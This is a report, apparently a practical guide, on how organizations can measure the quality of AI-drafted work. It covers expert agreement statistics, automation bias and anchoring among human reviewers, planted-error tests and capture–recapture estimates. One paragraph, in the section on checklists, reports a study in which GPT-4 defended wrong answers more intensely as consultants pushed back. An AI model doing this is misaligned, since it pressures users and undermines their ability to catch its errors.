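In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge criticisms of research papers, some written by human reviewers and some by AI. For 908 of these criticisms, two scientists judged each one independently. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. On whether a criticism came with enough evidence, they agreed 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12. Kappa was low because most criticisms were correct and well supported, so chance agreement was high.

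Kim and colleagues preferred another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict is rare. It gave 0.82 and 0.86, which they describe as almost perfect. For the letter firm's table it would give 0.91, mostly because of the 90 letters that neither reviewer questioned. Each reviewer flagged six letters, only two of which the other also flagged. The low kappa is a useful warning of this disagreement, which matters more than the high AC1 to a firm that wants to find errors.

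Neither measure means much in a tiny sample. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the claims attached to them. For ten citations from one of its datasets, kappa was −0.07 and AC1 was 0.85. Two dissenting verdicts out of 30 would be enough to produce both figures. To test its reviewers, the letter firm should give them a sample with many doubtful letters and exclude that sample from its estimate of the error rate.

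### How often professionals agree about AI's work

Experts tend to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers marked AI-made spreadsheets and presentations against detailed pass-or-fail criteria. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations answered a broader question. They compared whole pieces of work by AI and by professionals and chose the better one, taking over an hour per comparison.

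Legal and medical experts have found similar judgements difficult. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two reviewers trained in French law decided whether court rulings had applied an article of law without citing it. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts sorted 75 add-ons for medical research AI into ranks.

| Study | What the experts decided | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
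| Lau and colleagues | Whether the work met one criterion | 84.6% | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work was better | 71% | Not calculated |
| *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* | Whether a ruling applied an article | 66.6% | 0.33 |
| *MedSkillAudit* | Which rank an add-on deserved | 37.3% | 0.27, with partial credit for near misses |

In the OpenAI study, a tie counted as half an agreement if the other expert chose a side. Experts who chose sides by coin toss and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time, so an agreement rate of 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

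Large disagreements between experts can hide a real improvement in the AI or make a chance difference look like an improvement. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had two experts score AI analyses made with and without extra task instructions. The average scores for the two versions differed by 0.39 points, but the experts differed from each other by an average of 0.67 points on the same analysis. The study had too few outputs to tell whether the instructions had helped.

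Disagreement between experts also makes it harder to show that an AI is wrong. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, from May 2026, compares AI marks with human marks for 761 psychology essays. AI awarded the same degree class as the human examiners for 63% of Cambridge essays, 53% of Nottingham essays and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan essays. One can't tell how much of the mismatch is AI error without knowing how often a second human examiner would have awarded the same class. The researchers suspect that the universities differ because Cambridge marks covered the narrowest range, which makes a match more likely.

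### Written criteria and second opinions

Experts often disagree because they are answering slightly different questions, and written criteria can help. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested written standards for judging source quality with two experts who had not helped write them. On about 150 sources, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.83 for one standard and 0.69 for another, both above the study's minimum of 0.67.

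Breaking an output into parts also helps. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract. The lawyers split the answer into separate statements, check each one for relevance and against the contract, and then look for important omissions. Lawyers agreed more often when software laid out answers this way. The letter firm could likewise ask its reviewers whether the amount is right, whether the deadline is right and whether the firm can keep every promise, instead of whether the letter is good.

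The result depends heavily on who writes the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders separately wrote criteria for the same business-school questions. Their lists averaged 10.7 items, and two graders' lists for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 items.

*EnterpriseVal* recommends at least two graders who do the job themselves and don't know whether a person or an AI produced the work. If their agreement (kappa) is below 0.6, the company should rewrite its criteria before drawing any conclusion about the AI. The graders also shouldn't see each other's verdicts, because the second may then follow the first, just as reviewers tend to defer to an AI's draft. A second reading of 100 letters takes the firm another 17 hours, but comparing two independent reviews can also help it estimate how many errors both reviewers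 missed.

A third person can then settle the disagreements, which is called adjudication. At the letter firm this means eight letters, or 80 minutes' work. For *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two reviewers checked 100 cases in which an AI had reported a dispute over whether an earlier paper already contained a newer paper's idea. They agreed in 81 cases on whether the dispute was genuine, in 73 on whether the AI had named the right earlier paper, and in only 52 on the type of dispute, so the researchers dropped the question about type. A third reviewer, who could not see the others' verdicts, judged the 63 cases with any disagreement. The majority judged only 59 of the 100 disputes genuine.

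Adjudication can't correct an error that nobody disputes. The firm's third reviewer never sees the 90 letters that both colleagues passed.

### Comparing AI with human work

An organization can also mix AI outputs with work by its own employees and have experts mark both without knowing which is which. If a reviewer is too strict, both groups get lower marks, so the comparison may be fair even when neither error rate is accurate. It also shows managers the quality of the work the AI is replacing, and an error rate of 5% looks better if employees make errors in 8% of their letters.

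In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had a family doctor and GPT-4, now an old model, each summarize 70 invented patient records. Three other doctors rated the summaries, giving the doctor-written ones an average of 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's an average of 7.00. They noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctor-written summaries and 11 in GPT-4's.

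However, the raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90% of the time, so any prejudice for or against AI could have affected the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues had a similar problem, since some models had a recognizable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The letter firm could put all letters into one template and remove telltale phrases, but heavy editing would change the work being tested. And if the AI and the employees make the same mistake, comparing their letters won't reveal it.

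### When experts disagree for good reasons

Experts can still disagree after receiving written criteria and training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a written description of every point on the five-point scales and spent 90 minutes practicing together. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from inconsistency. They disagreed especially strongly about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

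One question was whether the AI had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because the AI rarely reminded users that it was not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the other gave a 4, so averaging their scores would give those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

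Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreements. An organization can do this by recording each expert's verdict with a short reason. Suppose one manager at the letter firm finds 5 errors in 100 letters and another finds 9, because the second objects to apologies that admit fault. The firm can report both figures until the task's owner decides whether its letters may admit fault. Averaging them to 7% would hide the decision the owner has to make. The firm must still choose whether to send each letter, but the record shows which ones were borderline.

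### Errors that all the experts share

Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of the month's 100 wrong letters quote last year's cancellation period, and nobody at the firm has noticed that it changed. Each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 80 wrong letters but none of these 20. One reviewer would catch 64 letters, and a majority vote of three would catch about 72. A much larger panel could catch nearly all 80, but it would still miss the 20 that quote the old period.

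These are correlated errors, which two or more checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Measures of agreement don't detect them, because the reviewers agree completely about the 20 letters. Experts who trained together, use the same outdated handbook or lack the same information are likely to make such errors. Radiologists who all read the same mammogram will all miss a cancer that doesn't show up on it. A biopsy could reveal their mistake, and the letter firm could find its errors by comparing the letters with the current contract.

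### What can an organization check without an expert?

A small business that uses AI to draft a contract or a tax memo may employ nobody who can judge the result. A careful employee can still check quite a lot:

| | A careful non-expert can check | An expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The source exists and contains the quoted words | The source supports the claim and still applies |
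| Numbers | The totals add up and match the original records | The method and assumptions are suitable |
| Consistency | Names, dates and figures match throughout | The whole document rests on a sound premise |
| Completeness | The draft covers everything in the request | The draft leaves out nothing important that the request failed to mention |

These checks can catch serious faults. Lau and colleagues found that AI agents often failed to keep their files consistent with one another. An employee doesn't need banking experience to notice that a slide and a spreadsheet show different revenue for the same year. But a legal citation can be real and still not support the argument, which is why *Is this Citation on Point?* used analysts with litigation experience.

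A checklist written by an expert lets a non-expert do more of the checking, though not always reliably. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a researcher who applied criteria written by a better-informed colleague. How much the two agreed varied widely between objects, and they agreed especially little on pictures of guide canes, which blind people use. The researcher lacked background knowledge that the colleague had taken for granted. An organization that pays for a checklist should also pay the expert to mark the first 20 or 30 outputs separately from the employee who uses it, and then discuss the differences with that employee.

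The employee can then do the routine checks and send the expert any output that only an expert can judge. The expert should also judge a random sample, because the employee won't know which of the remaining outputs are wrong. At ten minutes each, 60 outputs would take the expert ten hours. If three were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 14%, which is precise enough to identify a very bad AI but not to choose between two fairly good ones. The expert will also need the files that a good in-house reviewer would use. Without them, the business will repeat the mistake in the single-mammogram example.

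## How often do human reviewers miss AI errors?

Most organizations rely on an employee to read and correct each AI draft before anyone uses it. Unlike an expert who marks a small sample, this employee may have hundreds of drafts to check. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgement should lead one to correct it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people sometimes act on a system's wrong advice and sometimes overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

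### A trial with 1,339 teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had only one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

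A list beside the exercise showed the teachers which of the student's answers were right and which were wrong, so they only had to work out the mark and enter it. The researchers then measured how far each mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the mark of 5 would be 3 points off.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
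| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). This estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and region. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%.

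When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark with the label to 0.41 points further away, so the effect could still be as large as it was for harsh marks.

The difference between the labels was smaller than the error that remained under both. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark, the averages would mean that 46% kept the harsh mark when it was labelled as a colleague's and 53% when it was labelled as the AI's. For lenient marks, the figures would be 64% and 60%. But teachers could also choose a mark in between. Some may have been reluctant to give any student a 2, and the trial couldn't show how common this was because it had no group that marked the work without a suggestion.

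The extra deference to harsh AI marks was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasizes this result, but Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by age.

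### Doctors who answered patients from AI drafts

A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, is closer to the letter firm's work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarizes it. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

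On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The study included only four faulty drafts, too few to show which kinds of error doctors tend to miss, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies. But the faulty drafts made up 22% of the total, far more than in most workplaces. A reviewer who sees one bad letter in twenty may well be less alert than the doctors were.

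If the letter firm's reviewers also missed two thirds of errors, about 67 of the month's 100 wrong letters would reach customers, and the firm would log only the other 33. The firm can't know how many errors its own reviewers miss without testing them, for example with planted errors.

### Evidence that review helps

Some studies look much more encouraging. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are reported in *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI that writes clinical notes.

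Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two US health care organizations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. As a reference standard, the researchers transcribed each recording themselves, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

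| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who cut clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then cut the remaining 41 errors by about half, to 21. The doctors' task was harder in one respect, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. But when a company asks employees to check their own AI drafts, nobody like the transcriptionists corrects the drafts first. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors could increase if hospitals left all the editing to doctors.

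Two of the researchers separately marked the errors in 33 of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the missed errors were minor changes to ordinary words.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested an AI system that drafts discharge notes for a Seoul hospital's emergency department. Six doctors wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with the drafts.

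The researchers found one invented detail in the 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. That is a catch rate of 83%, with a Wilson interval of 44% to 97%, and we can't infer much about other errors from six attempts to catch this one. The doctors also had an unusual advantage, because they had written up the same patient themselves shortly before.

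Editing did not clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other doctors, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the raw AI drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness on average, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The small drop after editing was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. When a draft is already good, a reviewer has little to fix and can make it worse.

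In these medical studies, reviewers missed from about 9% of errors (the transcriptionists) to two thirds (the doctors who answered messages). At those rates, between 9 and 67 wrong letters would reach the letter firm's customers each month. The transcriptionists did well, but they had a recording to compare against, and many of the errors made no sense in context, such as "driving an Academy" instead of "driving a Camry", whereas an AI-drafted letter with the wrong refund amount still makes sense.

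### Law and software

In law, the clearest evidence comes from errors that reached the courts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still rising each year despite better models and penalties from judges. These filings show that review failed or never happened, but not how often, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing. Some of the filings came from people who represented themselves and had no colleague to check their work.

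Programmers normally submit changes to shared code for a colleague to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how often this review happened at all in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI changes was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group in the study, it fell below 30%.

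By June 2026, reviewers were also writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had written in early 2024, before programmers were using AI agents. They may have been paying less attention, or the code may have needed fewer comments. The rate also fell by 54% for changes without detectable AI use, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation unless much of the AI use went undetected.

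### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's judgement toward an answer one has already seen. The best way to measure it is to compare people who see the AI's answer with people who do the same task without seeing it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments. In the last, 243 people online decided whether images of invented tissue samples showed an invented disease. They only had to check whether dark or light cells were in the majority. Two groups saw an AI recommendation beside each of 60 samples. The recommendation was wrong for ten samples, all with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones.

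People who worked alone misjudged 4% of the 60/40 samples. People who saw the AI's wrong recommendation, without a warning about AI errors, misjudged 35%. Nearly all of them could presumably have judged the samples correctly alone, so the recommendation made their work worse. Anchoring may not be the only reason, since some people probably trusted the AI more than their own judgment.

The effect also lasted into a second round without AI recommendations. People who had used the AI without a warning still misjudged 24% of the 60/40 samples, while people who had always worked alone misjudged 6%. An employee who reads AI letters every day could learn to make the AI's mistakes in the same way. If the firm then uses that employee as its expert in a random audit, the employee will miss those mistakes.

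Reviewers can also anchor on the AI's wording. Song and colleagues compared the wording of the doctors' edited notes with the AI drafts and with notes the same doctors had written by hand. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI drafts and 0.69 against the doctors' own notes, though one doctor kept slightly closer to their own wording. A doctor can keep the AI's wording without making a mistake, but one who starts from the draft may not think of points it leaves out.

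### Fluent drafts and missing information

Human drafts often contain clues about where to look for errors. A trainee who doesn't understand a tax rule may write a vague paragraph about it, and an experienced manager will notice. *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* (Farrell, 2026), an opinion piece for accountants, argues that AI removes this clue because its work looks excellent even where it is wrong.

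The medical research fits this argument. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI notes scored higher for organization and readability than for accuracy, and the doctors who missed most of the faulty replies to patients thought highly of the drafts. Neither result proves that fluent writing caused anyone to miss an error. To show this, researchers would have to put the same errors into polished and clumsy drafts and compare how often reviewers catch them.

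Omissions are difficult to catch because they leave nothing on the page for a reviewer to doubt, whereas a wrong amount is visible. In one note studied by Zhou and colleagues, the doctor had prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that still read like a normal prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the words back.

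AI notes seem to contain more omissions than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes contained something invented, while the AI left out important content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. But 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in the UC Davis audit.

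Some omissions aren't failures of review. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 AI drafts, then checked the notes the six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of these 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item as the AI, which suggests that many of the items weren't very important. It could also mean that doctors and AI overlook the same things.

AI reviewers also miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

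### Too little time and unclear responsibility

Reviewers can't compare a draft with its source unless they have time to open the source. Checking each of the letter firm's 2,000 monthly letters against the customer's file takes 333 hours. If employees spent 32 seconds on each letter, the median time for an edited note in Seoul, they would finish in about 18 hours, which is enough time to proofread the letters but not to check them against the files.

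Some doctors do not read everything they sign. When the transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study couldn't understand a word, they left a conspicuous row of question marks for the doctor to replace. The marks remained in 16 of the 217 signed notes, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues suspect that doctors lacked the time for even a superficial review. The study didn't measure reading time, however, so it is weak evidence of how much an extra minute would help.

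Unclear responsibility is another plausible cause, since an employee may assume that the AI's supplier or a colleague has already checked the facts. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers in their study how responsible and able they considered the colleague or AI that had given the mark. For harsh marks, a statistical analysis linked 47% of the label's effect to perceived responsibility and 73% to perceived ability. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

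These percentages deserve little weight. The teachers answered the questions after giving their own mark, so those who had kept the AI's mark may have rated it favorably to justify that choice. The paper also reports that teachers generally considered the AI less able than a colleague, even when the mark was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

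Making one person answerable for a letter could even backfire. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow an AI's advice because they expect more blame for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly agreeing with it. If the letter firm names a responsible reviewer, it should also tell that person they won't get into trouble for reasonable corrections that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Do warnings help?

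Many organizations put a notice beside AI output saying it may contain mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in all three of their experiments. The figures below are the shares of samples that people misjudged when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

| Participants | What the warned group read | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
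| The same 175 students | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 198 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 30% |
| 243 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

Students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many of these mistakes as the uninformed students. Telling students that 80% were correct seemed to help less, but that group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The students given the 20% warning did no worse than the rest when the AI was right, so the warning didn't make them reject good advice.

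The general warning worked in the second experiment, but the same wording had no significant effect on AI-assisted work in the third. Even the warned group in the third experiment made eight times as many mistakes on these samples as people who worked without AI. A warning is easy to add, and one that gives a specific error rate may work better than a general caution. But the letter firm shouldn't count on a warning to help reviewers catch more errors. The participants read it once, just before a short task, whereas an employee who sees the same notice on every letter may soon stop reading it.

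People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still follow it when it does. The students who were told nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the trial with teachers, told Monash University that people need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training program to show them.

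Personal experience with AI errors might be more persuasive than a notice. In a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). But students who check more often are more likely to come across fabricated citations, so the experience may not have changed their behaviour.

Explanations of how the AI reached its answer aren't a dependable alternative. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

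### Judging first, linked sources and checklists

The studies of doctors and teachers offer only indirect evidence for these three remedies, and none of the studies gives a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

A reviewer who decides on an answer before seeing the AI's should be less prone to anchoring. The doctors in Seoul did something similar by writing their own notes first, and five of six then caught the splint the AI had invented. But Song and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who saw only the AI draft, so writing notes first may have made no difference. The doctors' edited notes still stayed close to the AI's wording.

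Writing every document twice would also cancel out the time the AI saves. The letter firm's reviewer could instead check only the most important facts independently, by looking up the customer's refund and deadline and writing them down before opening the AI's letter. This takes a minute or two and makes any difference from the letter easy to see.

Linked sources, such as a button beside each figure that opens its record, make it quicker to check a draft against the evidence. The transcriptionists, who worked with the original recordings, removed a much larger share of errors than the doctors who signed the notes. But they were also professional editors and had easier errors to find, so the recordings may not explain the whole difference. Links also lead only to sources for what the draft contains. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the customer's file and work out what the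 letter should have included.

Asking an AI to defend its answer is a worse check than opening the source. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. The model defended its answers more intensely the harder they pushed back. Walsh advises checking AI output outside the chat.

A checklist can remind reviewers to look for missing information, but the trial with teachers suggests that it has to do more than display the facts. The teachers had a complete list of right and wrong answers in front of them, and many still gave a mark far from the fair one. Goulas and colleagues didn't test whether teachers would have done worse without the list.

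A more demanding checklist would make the teacher count the right answers and calculate the mark before entering it. The letter firm's checklist could have the reviewer type in the refund amount from the billing system, the deadline from the contract and each question the customer asked. This would make it much harder to skip looking things up than if the reviewer only had to tick a box marked "amount checked".

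## How can an organization count the errors its reviewers miss?

Reviewers in the medical studies missed between 9% and two thirds of errors, so the letter firm can't rely on a catch rate from research. It can measure its own without an answer key for the real letters, either by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by having two people review the same letters separately and comparing what they find.

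### Planting known errors

Suppose the reviewers have 400 letters to check. A manager takes 20 old letters that someone has already checked carefully, copies them, puts one error in each copy and mixes the copies in with the 400. The reviewers catch 12 of the 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. They also find 12 errors in the real letters. If those 12 are 60% of the real errors, then

real errors = errors found ÷ catch rate = 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

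The reviewers probably missed about eight errors. Adding these to the 12 confirmed errors raises the AI's estimated error rate from 3% to about 5%.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real errors between 15 and 31. The reviewers may also have had good or bad luck with the real errors, and allowing for this widens the range to about 12 to 33. If the firm had planted 100 errors and the reviewers had caught 60, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to between 50% and 69%, but the range for the real errors would still be about 14 to 30. The firm would also need to review more real letters to narrow that range further.

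The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they found would imply a total of 40, not 20. Planted errors can easily be too obvious, as Litvak's were at first in the psychology papers. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had AI models insert errors into computer science papers and then filtered out the trivial ones. They used peer-reviewed papers, which should contain fewer genuine mistakes, because a reviewer who found one of those instead of the planted error would get no credit for it.

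The letter firm's best source is its AI's own past mistakes. It should include some that reviewers missed and someone else noticed later, since the mistakes reviewers caught are probably easier to spot than average.

Calculating a separate catch rate for each kind of error can change the answer. Suppose the planted errors are ten wrong amounts and ten omissions, and the reviewers catch nine of the wrong amounts and three of the omissions. The overall catch rate is still 12 out of 20. But if the 12 real errors they found are six wrong amounts and six omissions, the firm should estimate 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 7, wrong amounts and 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 omissions, for a total of about 27 errors. Litvak points out that this kind of correction fails for errors that nobody catches, because there is no catch rate to divide by.

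### Keeping planted errors away from customers

A hospital has shown that test cases can be planted safely in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer, including some that a radiologist had originally read as normal. The other 50 were from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years, so the researchers could also measure false alarms.

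The researchers gave each case an invented name, number and medical history, and kept it out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a planted case during normal work.

The letter firm could do much the same. Each planted letter needs an invented customer with an address that belongs to the firm and a matching file that the reviewer can check. The mailing system should block letters to these customers whatever the reviewer decides, and someone other than the reviewers should account for all 20 copies before the batch goes out. The firm also has to leave the planted letters out of its error log and random audits.

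Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not in which letters. The firm can tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If half the second batch have marks, the ecologists probably marked about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the number of errors.

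Suppose two people at the letter firm separately review the same 400 letters. The first finds A = 12 errors and the second finds B = 10, of which M = 6 are errors that the first also found. The second reviewer has caught 6 of the 12 errors that the first reviewer found, so the second reviewer's catch rate is about M/A, or 50%. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all N errors, then B = N × M/A. Rearranging this gives

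N = AB/M = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four have got past both of them.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 24 if the reviewers had found five errors in common instead of six, and 17 if they had found seven. An approximate 95% interval for the example runs from 17 to 31. For small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version of the formula, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(M + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4 here and still works if the reviewers found no errors in common. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, gives this version.

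The firm can't use the method if it keeps only each reviewer's total. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the firm needs to know how many errors only the first reviewer found (six here), how many only the second found (four) and how many both found (six). Two reviewers who flag the same letter for different reasons have not found the same error. The firm also has to remove false alarms before calculating the estimate. If each reviewer had also flagged two correct letters and the firm had counted them as errors, the estimate would have been 14 × 12 ÷ 6 = 28.

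### Why two reviewers usually give too low a figure

The formula works even if one reviewer is better than the other, but it assumes that neither reviewer's chance of finding an error depends on whether the other found it. This assumption rarely holds exactly, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the 400 letters contain ten more errors that neither reviewer can recognize, such as an out-of-date cancellation period. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 errors with six in common, and the formula still gives 20, but the true number is now 30.

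The estimate can be badly wrong even if every error has some chance of being found. Imagine 100 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each reviewer independently catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and so finds about 50. Both find about 41 of the same errors, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41 = 61 errors. Together the reviewers find about 59, so the firm would think they had missed only two errors when they had missed about 41.

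There is some evidence that when one person searching an image misses a target, a second searcher tends to miss it too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments with this result.

The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on deadlines, because they will find few of the same errors. Both should look for the same kinds of error, without seeing each other's notes.

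Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after colleagues inspect a document or program. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Eick and colleagues first did this in 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so these reviews could not show whether the estimates were right. Briand and colleagues later ran two experiments, with data from 12 and 13 professionals, on four requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, which were real mistakes from the original projects that the researchers had put back in.

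Two reviewers are not really enough for a suitable estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four. It also notes that capture–recapture was more accurate than a method that fits curves to defect data. With more reviewers, the firm can use versions of capture–recapture that account for some errors being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a review of the research that ranks two such versions among the three most effective.

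However, at ten minutes a letter, four people would need 267 hours in total to each read all 400 letters, while checking 20 planted letters takes just over three. Several independent reviewers make more sense for a single long report or contract. For the letters, the firm can treat the two-reviewer result as a probable minimum.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors on a much larger scale. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

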